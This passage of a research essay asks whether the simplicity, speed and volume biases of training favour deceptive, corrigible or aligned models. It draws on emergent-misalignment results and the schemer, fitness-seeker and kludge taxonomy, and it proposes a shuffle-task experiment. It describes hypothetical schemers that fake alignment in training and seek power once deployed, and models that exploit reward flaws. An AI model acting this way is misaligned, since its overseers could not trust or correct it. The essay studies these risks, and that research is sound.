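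| Training loss after random changes to the new weights | Rises more slowly | Volume |
| Further training without the penalty | The narrow solution turns into the general one | Low path dependence |
| Change in outputs from the original chat model | About twice as large, even on medical questions | None of the three |

The norm test gives the simplicity argument qualified support. It uses the norm of only the weights added in fine-tuning, so it measures the solution's distance from the chat model, not the length of its whole description. For the noise test, the researchers replaced the learned weights x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random and orthogonal to x. A solution that tolerates larger values of ε probably occupies a larger region of weight space, but most of a region's volume can lie along a few unusually long directions that random noise would miss.

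None of the tests measured speed. The two solutions ran in the same network with the same number of layers, so their running times did not differ. A speed argument would presumably still favour the general solution, since a model that is bad only at medicine has to check whether the question is medical. All three arguments therefore favour the general solution.

The general solution also had a lower loss on the training data than the narrow one, even when each was at its best norm, so ordinary gradient descent would favour it without any inductive bias. This is surprising, because the training data contained only bad medical advice, which both models could learn to give. A member of the team suggested that the narrow model's check for whether a question is medical sometimes fails, and that rare failures raise the loss a lot. Suppose the general model gives the desired bad answer a probability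 of 0.5 every time, for an average loss of 0.69. If the narrow model gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases and 0.001 in the rest, its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its loss is also higher, at 0.83. A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could err on the side of treating a question as medical. Turner and Soligo had not tested the explanation.

If this is right, simplicity matters here only because it improves performance, since the rule with fewer conditions has fewer ways to go wrong.

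Very small datasets reversed the outcome. Without any penalty, the model became narrowly misaligned when trained repeatedly on about four examples with the smallest adapter, or 15 to 25 with the largest. However, it gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases the misaligned answers were all in Mandarin. The pattern resembles the effect of critical dataset size in grokking.

### What pretraining adds

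Turner and Soligo point out that their explanation leaves open the larger question of why a chat model already contains a concept of general misalignment that a small change can switch on. In a network with random weights, "be harmful on every subject" would surely take longer to describe than "give bad medical advice", but in a pretrained model it seems to take less.

One commenter illustrated this by measuring a rule's length by the prompt needed to state it. GPT-4o had written the training data from a short prompt asking for subtle misalignment, and a model can imitate the data by learning to behave as if it had been given a similar prompt. A rule that applies only to medical questions needs a slightly longer prompt. In his experience, changing a model's personality is also easier than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only when given a password.

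For a pretrained model M, the relevant description length of a function f is K(f | M), the length of the shortest program that computes f when it can use M. The volume of f becomes the share of weight settings near M's weights that compute f, and speed depends on which computations M already carries out. All three arguments still apply to fine-tuning in this form, but pretraining may almost entirely determine how they rank functions, and it can reverse the ranking they give for a random network.

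Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that a model's earlier training matters. The models' activations on evaluation questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how misaligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards, though this doesn't prove that the activations cause the misalignment. The researchers also tried to steer training towards other solutions by changing the learning schedule, but did not find a strong run that stayed better aligned in general with a similar or lower training loss. This second result fits low path dependence, but it could equally mean that the general solution fits the data best from wherever fine-tuning starts.

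*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a more direct test that varied the pretraining data. Each task had a normal and a misaligned version, and the misaligned version made up between 32.5% and 100% of the pretraining examples. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to be misaligned on one task in one domain. For an easy task, the proportion hardly affected how far the misalignment spread to other domains, which stayed at 15% to 18%. For a hard task, the spread relative to the misalignment in the original domain rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37 as the proportion increased. Pretraining therefore mattered more when the behaviour was hard to learn, and something else determined how widely the models generalised on the easy task.

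Pretraining might also make good goals easy to learn. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that language models learn very early, from human text, what words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Knowing what honesty is doesn't make a model honest, and the emergent misalignment results suggest that a harmful character can be easy to learn too. Still, if human concepts are the easiest to learn as goals, Hubinger's picture of a deceptive model with some arbitrary simple goal becomes less plausible.

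### Motives that training cannot tell apart

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model is based on what training selects rather than on a prior over solutions. It is used to work out which patterns of thinking would cause themselves to have influence once developers deploy the AI. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives three main answers. A fitness-seeker pursues that influence, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake. A schemer pursues influence as a means to some long-term goal. A kludge pursues a collection of proxies that happen to do well in training, much as the CoinRun agent did.

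The best-performing versions of all three behave identically in training, so choosing between them with this model requires another assumption. If a language model exploits a flaw in its reward, any of the three motives could be responsible. Their behavior differs in deployment, where the schemer would try to gain power and a kludge would be unlikely to manage something so unfamiliar.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, so simplicity and speed biases both favour it. If we add a reward-seeker with 210 bits and 22 steps to the worked example, it beats the corrigible model at any speed penalty, and it beats the deceptive model once the penalty exceeds 1.25 bits per step. Hubinger's three classes leave out this candidate, so deception looks like the only way to have a short goal.

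Hubinger thinks models that want reward are unlikely. Reward could mean the result of a calculation, the state of some transistors or several other things, and he expects all of these to be complicated to specify in terms of the world the model acts in. He adds that developers could train against such models by changing the stored reward while keeping the human's instructions the same. His first point depends on which concepts are simple for the model to represent, and reward may well be one of them if the model was trained on a lot of text about machine learning.

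The post on behavioural selection also warns that its model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main source of an AI's motives, and the influence that AIs may come to have on one another's motives during deployment, much as human culture shapes people's motives. The simplicity, speed and volume arguments leave out both too, because they concern only the AI that training produces.

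## Can each argument fit any result by changing its prior?

All three arguments can explain why the CoinRun agents went right and why training on bad medical advice made a model broadly misaligned. These explanations mean little unless a different result could have counted against the arguments. Each argument depends on a prior that its supporters have so far only partly specified, so they can still adjust it once they know the result.

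### The choice of machine

Supporters of the simplicity argument have to choose the reference machine that defines K. They often reply that the choice hardly matters, because of the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and W there is a constant c such that, for every function f,

K_W(f) ≤ K_U(f) + c.

W can run any program written for U if it first reads an interpreter, which is a program that makes W behave like U. The constant c is the length of the shortest such interpreter, and c′ is the length of the shortest program that makes U behave like W. Neither constant depends on f.

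In the worked example with invented numbers, the deceptive model takes 200 bits and the corrigible model 240. If these are lengths on U, the deceptive model takes at most 200 + c bits on W and the corrigible model at least 240 − c′. These bounds guarantee the same ranking on W only if c + c′ is less than 40.

We can easily build a machine that reverses this ranking. Suppose 60 of the corrigible model's 240 bits are a routine that finds out what the developers want, and let W be a copy of U with this routine built into its hardware. If a program starts with 0, W runs the rest as U would. If it starts with 1, W loads the routine first. The corrigible model now takes 181 bits and the deceptive model 201 (assuming it has no use for the routine), so the corrigible model is about a million times as likely as the deceptive one, whereas on U it was about a trillion times less likely. Here c is 1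 and c′ is a little over 60. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text, and an interpreter for an everyday programming language is usually far longer.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) distinguishes two ways of using the invariance theorem. If we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero. A constant of 1,000 bits adds only 0.001 bits per symbol to a sequence of a million symbols. But if we fix one sequence and then choose the machines, the gap between its two complexities "can be literally anything". A trained model's goal is like that single sequence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a ranking of goals by complexity stays the same when the machine changes.

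The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts a sequence by mixing the predictions of all possible programs, with more weight on shorter ones. If a program has weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence. A badly chosen machine that makes the best program 40 bits longer raises this limit by only 40 bits, which is negligible over a million examples. But the data can correct for a badly chosen machine only if the programs it favours make worse predictions. Hubinger's three classes of model behave identically in training, so the data cannot correct for a machine that favours the wrong class.

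Ebtekar and colleagues use a small example to show how much simplicity depends on the choice of language. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we know only that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. One is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. Another is f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic modulo 19, which gives f(0) = 9. The first seems simpler to almost everyone, but it would take longer to write in a language that had the second as a built-in operation. They also cite a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that even Solomonoff's priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over sequences of any given finite length.

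Belrose and Pope use this dependence against the simplicity argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then it just means "likely", and our intuitions about which goals are simple are no evidence about which are likely. They also parody the simplicity argument by reasoning that a network that overfits can compute something trivial outside its training set, such as a constant, so overfitting is simpler and SGD should prefer it. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function seems far from simple. He is right for any ordinary language, because the program must describe which inputs belong to the training set. This weakens the parody, but Belrose and Pope's point about the meaning of "simple" still stands.

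### Choices about speed and volume

Supporters of the speed argument can count serial steps or total operations, use worst-case or average time, and impose a hard cap, a logarithmic penalty or a linear one. Some treat the number of parameters as a stand-in for running time. If they mix speed with simplicity, they can also choose c, the penalty in bits for each step. In the worked example, changing c alone can make any of the three models the favored one.

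The mixture still rules out some results. A model that is both longer and slower than another loses to it at every c. A model can also be ruled out without being both longer and slower than any single rival. Suppose a fourth model takes 280 bits and 21 steps, making it shorter than the internally aligned model (300 bits, 20 steps) and faster than the corrigible one (240 bits, 22 steps). It beats the corrigible model only if c is above 40 and the internally aligned model only if c is below 20, so it can never beat both. If training reliably produced this model, the linear mixture would be wrong.

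A supporter could still account for the result by changing the form of the penalty. Under a hard cap of 21 steps, the fourth model is favored because it is the shortest one that fits. If the supporter may also change the reference machine, they can even defend a model that was longer and slower than its rival on the original machine.

For volume, the main choice is the measure on parameters. One commenter proposed counting every value that a fixed number format allows. About half of all values in the common 32-bit floating-point format are larger than 1 in absolute value, and the largest are around 10^38. Developers usually start training with weights much smaller than 1, so a measure based on those starting weights could give very different volumes.

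Supporters also have to decide which solutions belong to a class. Volume is better than plain counting here, because a class has the same total volume however finely one divides it, but the odds still depend on where one draws the boundary between classes. In the example, the corrigible model has 32 times the volume of the deceptive class. Suppose half of the corrigible volume belongs to models whose pointer is slightly off and leads to the approval of whoever is watching. A researcher who still calls these models corrigible reports odds of 32 to 1 in favour of corrigibility, while one who groups them with the deceptive models as "misaligned" reports odds of 17 to 16 against it for the same networks.

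### Can the universal prior settle the matter?

The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of machine, but its defenders reply that priors built on different machines almost certainly converge on the same predictions as the data accumulate. No program can calculate such a prior, so they propose approximating it, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. Sven Neth argued in 2023 that they cannot give both replies. As Sterkenburg explains, two computable approximations need not converge, even on data from a computable source.

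This follows from an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable rule that assigns a probability to the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a computable sequence that the rule never learns to predict. At each step, we write down a bit to which the rule gives a probability of at most one half. Every approximation therefore fails to predict some computable sequences, and two approximations can fail on different ones, so their disagreement may never disappear.

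Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity contributes anything to Solomonoff's guarantee. The guarantee holds because the mixture gives some weight to every candidate, and it holds for any computable choice of weights. A mixture that preferred longer programs up to a billion bits would have the same guarantee with different constants. Ten years earlier, in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), he had concluded that the theory gives no justification for preferring simple hypotheses. He regarded its supposed simplicity as an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that a computable process generates the data.

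Learning theory offers no better support. Its standard bounds guarantee that a rule chosen from a short list will do about as well on new data as on the training data, but the list needn't contain simple rules. In the example with numbers from 0 to 18, there are 361 straight lines and 361 cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², so a learner restricted to either list gets the same guarantee. The theory doesn't identify which list contains a good rule. Ebtekar and colleagues name Daniel Herrmann, who has written about Occam's razor in learning theory, along with Neth and Sterkenburg, as critics of Solomonoff induction as a gold standard.

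Mingard and colleagues noted a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff induction and neural networks with the simplicity bias they had measured, and suggested exploring formal arguments about the optimality of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the measurement interesting but thinks that calling the networks' prior a proxy for the universal prior adds little and may not even be meaningful. He points out that for any computable learning method, one can design a universal machine that emulates only that method within the chosen limits on length and time. The method then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, so the claim that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction would be true however the networks behaved.

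This objection damages any argument that goes straight from K to a conclusion about goals, but it doesn't undermine the experiments. The Lempel-Ziv measure uses a fixed procedure to give each string one number, so Valle Pérez and colleagues could have found that the most frequent functions had high complexity. Nobody has a procedure for measuring the length of a trained model's goal.

### Tying the machine to the network

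Ebtekar and colleagues accept that "simplicity" can stand for any preference and propose using accessibility instead. Their reference machine is connected to all the information the learner already has, and they call this combination the learner's information vantage point. They measure how inaccessible something is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. For the text of *Hamlet*, that pointer is as long as the text itself for a reader with no other resources, a short command for a computer with an internet connection, and three words for someone who has memorised the play.

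They prove that, from this vantage point, a predictor can do much better than Solomonoff induction only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. They also prove that no short program can create such information. A poor choice of machine is then no longer a problem, because the vantage point includes any better machine the learner has access to.

This removes much of the freedom in principle, because the engineer who builds a system determines what it can access. It doesn't yet settle a dispute about goals, since the theorem compares predictors by their loss, and the three classes of model have the same loss in training. Someone also has to specify what the vantage point contains. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the weights for a pretrained one. In the example, the corrigible model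 is shorter if pretraining has already taught the network the 60-bit routine for finding out what developers want, and the deceptive model is shorter if it hasn't. A supporter therefore needs to measure what the network knows before seeing which goal it learns.

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose argued that simplicity, speed and circuit priors don't apply to deep learning, because it searches over the parameters of one circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than over programs or circuits of varying length. Hubinger replied that it is trivially easy to restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size and that he usually does so, and Belrose asked for an example.

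Programs can be written as bit strings of a fixed length, on a machine that ignores whatever comes after a program's end, much as a computer ignores comments in code. Shorter programs then account for more of the strings, so counting strings ranks programs in the same order as the ordinary simplicity prior. Hubinger's reply is therefore correct for a machine of this kind.

Spare parameters may still affect a neural network's output. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that neurons in a wide network can be idle, but only if certain weights are zero. Once the size is fixed, the simplicity argument becomes a volume argument about one particular network, and its supporters can no longer choose the machine. Most of the preference for speed also disappears, because every solution in an ordinary network of fixed size takes the same time to run.

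The two came close to agreeing on a suitable prior. Hubinger said that Solomonoff induction is wrong in many ways and that people should instead use whatever prior is closest to deep learning and still allows theoretical reasoning. Belrose suggested the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of very wide networks with random weights. Hubinger answered that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it is tricky to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose said she had not seen anyone make a counting argument for scheming on that basis.

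### What flexibility costs

Suppose researchers train a network 20 times from different random weights on a task with two solutions, one short but slow and the other longer but faster. Eleven runs end with the short, slow solution.

A supporter of the volume argument had measured the two volumes, found them equal and predicted a rate of 50%. A supporter of the simplicity argument had predicted 90%, which allows for a few runs that get stuck. The 11 successes and 9 failures favour the volume model by

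0.5^20 / (0.9^11 × 0.1^9) ≈ 3,000 to 1.

Now suppose the supporter of simplicity had said only that the short solution would turn up at some rate, treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. We score this model by averaging p^11(1 − p)^9 over every rate p. The volume model now wins by only about 3.4 to 1. The table gives the probability of getting exactly 11 or exactly 18 short solutions in 20 runs.

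| Model | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, fixed at 50% | 16% | 0.02% |
| Simplicity, fixed at 90% | 0.005% | 28.5% |
| Simplicity, any rate equally likely | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Simplicity, rate chosen after the result | 17.7% | 28.5% |

The model that allows any rate gives each of the 21 possible results the same probability. A result of 11 therefore doesn't count heavily against it, but a result of 18 would have been six times as probable under the fixed simplicity model. Supporters who choose the flexible model avoid strong evidence against their argument, but they also lose most of the support they would get from a correct prediction.

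In the last row, the supporter adjusts the prior to fit after seeing the result. With 11 successes the best-fitting rate is 55%, and this model narrowly beats the volume model. But its probabilities for the 21 possible results add up to about 630% instead of 100%. It appears to do well on every result because the rate is chosen afterward, so it predicts none of them. A supporter of the simplicity argument who changes the reference machine until the short solution should turn up 55% of the time also makes no prediction.

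More runs of the same kind would hardly help to tell the two models apart. After 11 successes in 20 runs, the model that began with every rate equally likely gives a probability of 12/22, or about 55%, that the next run will find the short solution, which makes it nearly identical to its rival. Its supporter still could not explain the rate or predict how it would change in a different network.

### The same problem in models of the mind

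Psychologists who describe the mind as a Bayesian learner also have to choose a prior. In their account, people learn quickly from few examples because they start with sensible expectations, including a preference for simple explanations. The worry is that a suitable prior can make almost any behaviour look rational. Sterkenburg cites Max Albert's general version of this complaint, that one can reconstruct any conclusion after the fact as the result of a Bayesian inference.

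Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested one such account in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. McCoy and Griffiths had earlier used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones from little data. Their tasks were artificial languages, such as the one whose sentences are "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on, and simpler languages came up more often. The networks then learned new languages much better, and McCoy and Griffiths concluded that they had learned a Bayesian prior for simplicity.

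Goodale and colleagues suspected that the networks had instead learned useful mechanisms, such as a way of counting. They reasoned that if the networks absorb a simplicity prior, training on mostly complex languages should make them worse. If the networks learn mechanisms, the variety of languages should matter little as long as training requires the right mechanism, and the benefit should disappear in a network that can't form it.

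Researchers generated 5,000 languages, spread evenly by description length, and varied how often networks saw simple or complex ones during training. They also trained networks on a single language each. Networks trained without any preference for simple languages could do equally well, and training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on all 5,000. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't count in the same way.

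A defender of the Bayesian account can still reply that the networks learned some prior, because Grant and colleagues had shown theoretically that this kind of meta-learning can be interpreted as learning one. As Goodale and colleagues point out, it may not be the prior the researchers intended, or one that anybody can interpret. Their experiment doesn't refute this reply, but only because the reply predicts nothing the experiment could contradict.

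A better reply would be to change the description language. If counting is a built-in operation for these networks, a formal language that requires counting has a short description, and a simplicity prior may still explain the results. That would be a new hypothesis, which a supporter could test by predicting which other formal languages the networks should learn easily.

### Revising a prior or rescuing it

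Carlsmith suggested a similar standard in his reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He separated arguments that try to stay agnostic about SGD's biases from arguments that name a particular bias. If Belrose and Pope infer from the success of neural networks that SGD prefers models of some type X, he wrote, they should say what X is. He also wanted to know what X predicts about goal misgeneralisation that doesn't involve scheming. A revised prior is legitimate if it makes falsifiable predictions about cases other than the one that prompted the revision.

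Some revisions make the simplicity argument easier to refute. For example, by adding a penalty for imperfect predictions to description length, Marty and colleagues could predict how much data would make networks switch from one clue to another.

Hubinger's answer to the objection about the pointer also passes. It keeps the deceptive model short only by making it slower, so a weaker speed penalty is enough to favor the corrigible model. But if training produces an honest model and a supporter of the simplicity argument then says that honesty must have a short description, the supporter has only renamed the result. The simplicity argument about schemers has little protection against this without an independent way to measure the length of a goal's description.

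Supporters of the speed argument have more ways to redefine their prior, but they can count steps and operations, and developers who penalise long reasoning know the penalty because they set it. Even an unknown penalty can become testable after one result. If training in the worked example produced the corrigible model, the penalty c would have to lie between 5 and 30 bits per step. The same network, trained in the same way, should then prefer a solution that is 100 bits shorter and two steps slower than its rival, and reject one that is 60 bits shorter and 20 steps slower. If one of these predictions failed and a supporter then switched from counting steps to counting operations, they would be changing the prior to fit the result. No result can count against the vaguer claim that ordinary training has some bias towards speed, because it doesn't specify a penalty or a unit.

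Hubinger also told Belrose that he had once thought a preference for small circuits might rule out deceptive alignment, but now believes it doesn't. He added that finding any prior that reasonably rules out deception seemed out of reach, and that he was more optimistic about experiments.

In small networks, the volume argument is the easiest of the three to specify in advance, because developers know the distribution from which they draw the initial weights, and researchers can estimate volumes without looking at what training finds. This let Peleg and Hein produce evidence against a simple version of the argument by showing that width helped trained networks but not random ones. Pakman and colleagues then proposed that volume matters more as the training set grows. This is a legitimate revision because it makes predictions for other tasks and larger datasets. The argument becomes much harder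 to refute if supporters can blame every failure on training that stopped too soon.

The volume argument loses most of this advantage for goals in large models. Researchers cannot estimate the volumes precisely enough, and they would have to agree on which networks count as deceptive before measuring the volume those networks occupy.

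## What experiment could tell the arguments apart?

A useful experiment changes a factor whose effect the arguments predict differently and keeps everything else as fixed as possible. The table gives the direction of the effect each argument predicts among solutions that fit the training data equally well, assuming training runs long enough to settle.

| Change | Simplicity | Speed | Volume | Do at least two disagree? |
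|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | Towards shorter programs in a looped network | Towards fewer operations in an ordinary network, no change in a looped one | No change in a ReLU classifier without constant terms, otherwise undetermined | Yes |
| Tighter limit on serial steps | No change until the favoured solution no longer fits, then a jump | No change while the favoured solution fits | Gradually towards solutions with fewer steps | Yes |
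| More training steps on the same examples | Towards the shortest solution in every run | No change unless training penalises running time | Towards a mix that matches the volumes | Yes |
| More examples that every solution fits | No change | No change | Towards the solution with the lower learning coefficient | Yes |
| More parameters, by widening | No change once the short solution fits | No change under a penalty on serial steps | Undetermined until someone measures the volumes | No |

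Weight decay and step limits are the easiest of these to vary over a wide range, so the test described here combines the two.

### A task with three known solutions

The experiment uses 64 symbols and two random shuffles of them, A and B. The network receives a starting symbol and a sequence of four shuffles, and must output the resulting symbol. Each sequence consists of two pairs, and each pair is AB, BA or BB, which makes nine sequences and 576 questions. The pair AA never occurs in training.

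The network can apply the four shuffles one at a time, learn each pair as a single shuffle and apply two of those, or store the result of each of the nine sequences. A shuffle written as a list has 64 entries of 6 bits each, or 384 bits, and these lists account for most of each solution's length.

| | Step by step | Pairs | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists in the program | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Bits in those lists | 768 | 1,152 | 3,456 |
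| Serial steps | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lists stored in an ordinary network | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Answers to questions left out of training | Right | Right | Mostly wrong |
| Answers to sequences with the pair AA | Right | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |

An ordinary network needs a separate copy of a list in every layer that uses it, so the step-by-step solution needs eight lists and the pairs solution needs six. If a solution's volume shrinks with the number of bits its weights must store, the pairs solution occupies the largest share of parameter space. Simplicity favours the step-by-step solution, and a steep enough speed penalty favours lookup. With a penalty of c bits per step, the pairs solution is favoured for any c between 192 and 2,304. With eight symbols instead of 64, those limits fall to 12 and 144.

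Training might be unable to reach one of the solutions. To check, researchers can build each solution into a network by hand and continue ordinary training from there. If training then removes the solution, researchers should leave it out of the forecasts.

### Forecasts before results

Researchers should settle each measure on practice tasks that use other shuffles. For length, they could borrow the method of Marty and colleagues, who predicted when networks would switch clues from how hard each clue was to learn separately. If the nine sequences give nine unrelated shuffles, only lookup works, and the extra loss before the network has learned them measures the length of the lookup solution. Replacing the pairs with three unrelated shuffles gives the same measurement for the pairs solution. The method takes a lot of computation because every point on the learning curve needs networks trained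 from scratch. Marty and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and averaged only three runs at each of the larger dataset sizes.

Researchers know how many serial steps each solution takes because they constructed it. They can estimate its volume with the sampling methods of Pakman and colleagues, as long as the networks are small.

Supporters of each argument then publish how often they expect each solution to appear in each condition. They also have to publish the choices behind the forecast, such as the reference machine, the penalty c and the distribution of initial weights. A supporter of the simplicity argument who uses the ordinary network as the reference machine would forecast the pairs solution, because it needs fewer stored lists. Choosing that reference machine is reasonable only if the supporter does so before the runs.

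Allowing AA as a fourth pair would test the step limit more sharply. The step-by-step and pairs solutions would then both need eight lists in an ordinary network, so the volume forecast would depend on how many ways there are to place their steps in the layers. With eight layers, there are 70 ways to place four steps and 28 ways to place two, so about 71% of runs should end with the step-by-step solution. With four layers, there is 1 way to place four steps and there are 6 ways to place two, so the forecast falls to 14%. Under the simplicity argument, runs should end with the step-by-step solution in both cases, because it needs two lists and the pairs solution needs four. The volume figures depend on the rough assumption that unused layers can hold any weights.

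### How many runs?

The experiment has 24 conditions, which combine two kinds of network (looped and fixed-depth), four strengths of weight decay (including zero) and three step limits (eight, four and two). In each condition, researchers train many networks from different random weights and count how often each solution appears.

Suppose the volume argument predicts that a solution will appear in 50% of runs in one condition, and the simplicity argument predicts 90%. With 13 runs, researchers can accept the 90% prediction if the solution appears at least 10 times. They will wrongly accept it 4.6% of the time if the true rate is 50%, and wrongly reject it 3.4% of the time if the true rate is 90%. With fewer runs, no threshold keeps both error rates below 5%. But over 24 conditions, one wrong conclusion would be unsurprising. With 25 runs per condition and a threshold of 19, both error rates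 fall below 1%, and the 24 conditions take 600 runs in total.

Forecasts that are closer together take far more runs to tell apart, about 270 per condition for 50% and 60% with 5% errors. The true rate may also match neither forecast. A rate of 70% would pass the threshold of 19 in about a third of experiments, so researchers should publish the counts and compare the likelihoods, not just report which side of the threshold the result fell on.

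Some runs will fail to learn the task, especially in looped networks. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports training ten looped networks on each of several kinds of nested expression. One of the ten failed on Boolean expressions and one on a task with nested lists. If a tenth of runs fail, researchers need about 28 runs to get 25 usable ones. They should also report the failures, because runs that would have reached a hard-to-learn solution may fail more often.

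### The closest existing experiments

In the most similar published study, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers. All the networks they compared sorted perfectly, but some still did so without the second attention layer (which gathers information from other positions). In the others, removing that layer reduced the accuracy on whole sequences to about zero. Only the networks that used both layers could also sort much longer lists.

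With equal initial weights in both layers, 26 of 100 networks used both layers. All 100 did when the researchers raised the scale of the second layer's initial weights from 0.010 to 0.013, and none did when they instead raised the first layer's to 0.012. A general bias towards fewer serial steps would have favoured the one-layer solution, so if ordinary training has such a bias, it is weak enough for a 30% change in the scale of one layer's initial weights to overcome it. The volume argument allows initial weights to matter, but its supporters would have to show that the volumes changed by the right amount. Gatmiry and colleagues were studying how networks sort and didn't measure either solution's volume.

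They also continued training 775 networks of various widths from 60,000 to 100,000 steps. No network switched solution, although 16 stopped solving the task. This counts against the prediction that longer training brings every run to the shortest solution, but the evidence is limited because the learning rate was falling towards zero during those extra steps.

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, tested combinations of weight decay strength and initial weight scale on a task much like the one above. Ali trained small transformers to combine two of eight fixed shuffles of 16 symbols, using 45 of the 64 possible pairs, and tested them on the other 19. Without decay, they got about 15% of the new pairs right. At the best settings they averaged 90%, but for most initial scales, increasing decay further brought accuracy back to about 15%. Comparing only two decay strengths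 could therefore suggest that decay helps, hurts or does nothing, depending on the two strengths.

Decay during only the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps had no effect, while the same decay during the next 5,000 raised accuracy to 93%. So large an effect is surprising, because at the reported learning rate and decay strength, a weight that got no gradient would shrink by only about 6% over 5,000 steps. Most of these results come from three runs per setting, so they need replication.

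### What else changes with each setting

Weight decay also changes how fast a network learns. Many networks normalise each layer's output to a fixed size, so halving the layer's weights leaves the normalised output unchanged but doubles the gradient. One step of plain gradient descent then changes the weights four times as much relative to their size. By keeping the weights small, stronger decay acts partly like a higher learning rate. Researchers can check for this by running each strength of decay at several learning rates.

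Weak weight decay also delays grokking, so if every network trains for the same number of steps, some may not have settled by the end. If each trains until it settles, those with weak decay train for many more steps. Researchers should therefore report results from both setups.

The effect of width is hard to separate from that of initialisation. Gatmiry and colleagues found that every network used both layers at an embedding size of 32 and none did at 80. If each weight starts at the same scale, a sum over 80 random inputs is about 1.6 times as large as a sum over 32, and much smaller changes in scale had already reversed the result. Shrinking the initial weights as the network widens keeps the sums about the same size but changes the individual weights. Either choice also changes the distribution that defines volume, so the volume forecast has to be recalculated for each width.

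A step limit can make the solutions stop fitting equally well. A two-layer network can't apply four shuffles in turn. It may instead learn a mixture, such as using pairs for most questions and a stored table for the rest, or it may get some training questions wrong. Either result would reflect lost accuracy as well as inductive bias. Researchers should therefore compare only conditions in which hand-built networks show that the remaining solutions still fit perfectly.

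For the data row of the table, the task needs more examples that don't teach the network anything new about the shuffles. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* describes a way to add them by giving each number two or three interchangeable names. Three names per number would turn the 576 questions into 1,728 without adding any entries to the lists. Every version of a held-out question would have to stay out of training.

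### Finding out what a network learned

The simplest test is to check how networks behave on inputs where the solutions differ, such as sequences with AA. But different solutions can produce the same behaviour. In the sorting study, networks with one attention head per layer (heads are the units that do the attending) could sort longer lists only if they used both layers, but with two heads, networks that used only one layer could do it too. When the task was to find the smallest number, the one-layer solutions did better on long inputs than the two-layer ones. A test that identifies the solution in one design can therefore mislead in another.

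Behaviour can also suggest the wrong description of a goal. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the agents that had chosen a yellow gem over a red line, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one arbitrary colour channel.

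Circuit analysis instead examines the network's internal workings. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a procedure that could sort hundreds of runs automatically. The researchers knew three circuits that could solve their task, so they rebuilt each trained network three times, keeping one circuit each time, and chose the version with the lowest loss on a fixed set of questions. This procedure always picks one circuit, even if the network uses two. Some networks do use two, since many of the two-layer sorters didn't need the second layer when the next number was only one higher. In a related coin-change task, networks varied continuously in how much they relied on that layer.

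Researchers can also disagree about whether two circuits are different solutions. Gatmiry and colleagues cite a 2023 finding of two algorithms for modular addition, called the clock and the pizza, and a later argument that some apparently different solutions are versions of the same algorithm. Experimenters need to define the classes before the runs, or the counts will depend on who sorts the circuits.

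Scherlis and Belrose found that their local volume estimate depends heavily on the cutoff they choose for changes in a network's outputs. At very small cutoffs, rounding errors made one network's estimated volume collapse, and at large ones their correction for unusually long directions stopped working. They also worry that an elaborate correction could favour one network over another, so they always show the uncorrected estimate too. In the shuffle task, researchers could compare the estimates with direct sampling in the smallest networks. Agreement wouldn't guarantee accuracy in larger networks, but a wrong ranking would rule the estimator out.

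### Would the result carry over to goals?

If one argument's forecasts hold in nearly all 24 conditions and the others fail, the case for applying that result to large pretrained models is that the arguments are meant to be general. Hubinger's claim about deceptive models depends on training preferring short descriptions among solutions that fit equally well. If training shows no such preference even when researchers know the solutions and can measure their lengths, there is less reason to expect it when nobody can measure them. A supporter could reply that the preference appears only in large networks, but would then have to predict the size at which it appears.

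Goals also seem to vary between training runs, as solutions do in the sorting study. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that retraining an agent with only the random seed changed could alter its preference. So for goals too, it may be best to forecast how often each outcome appears.

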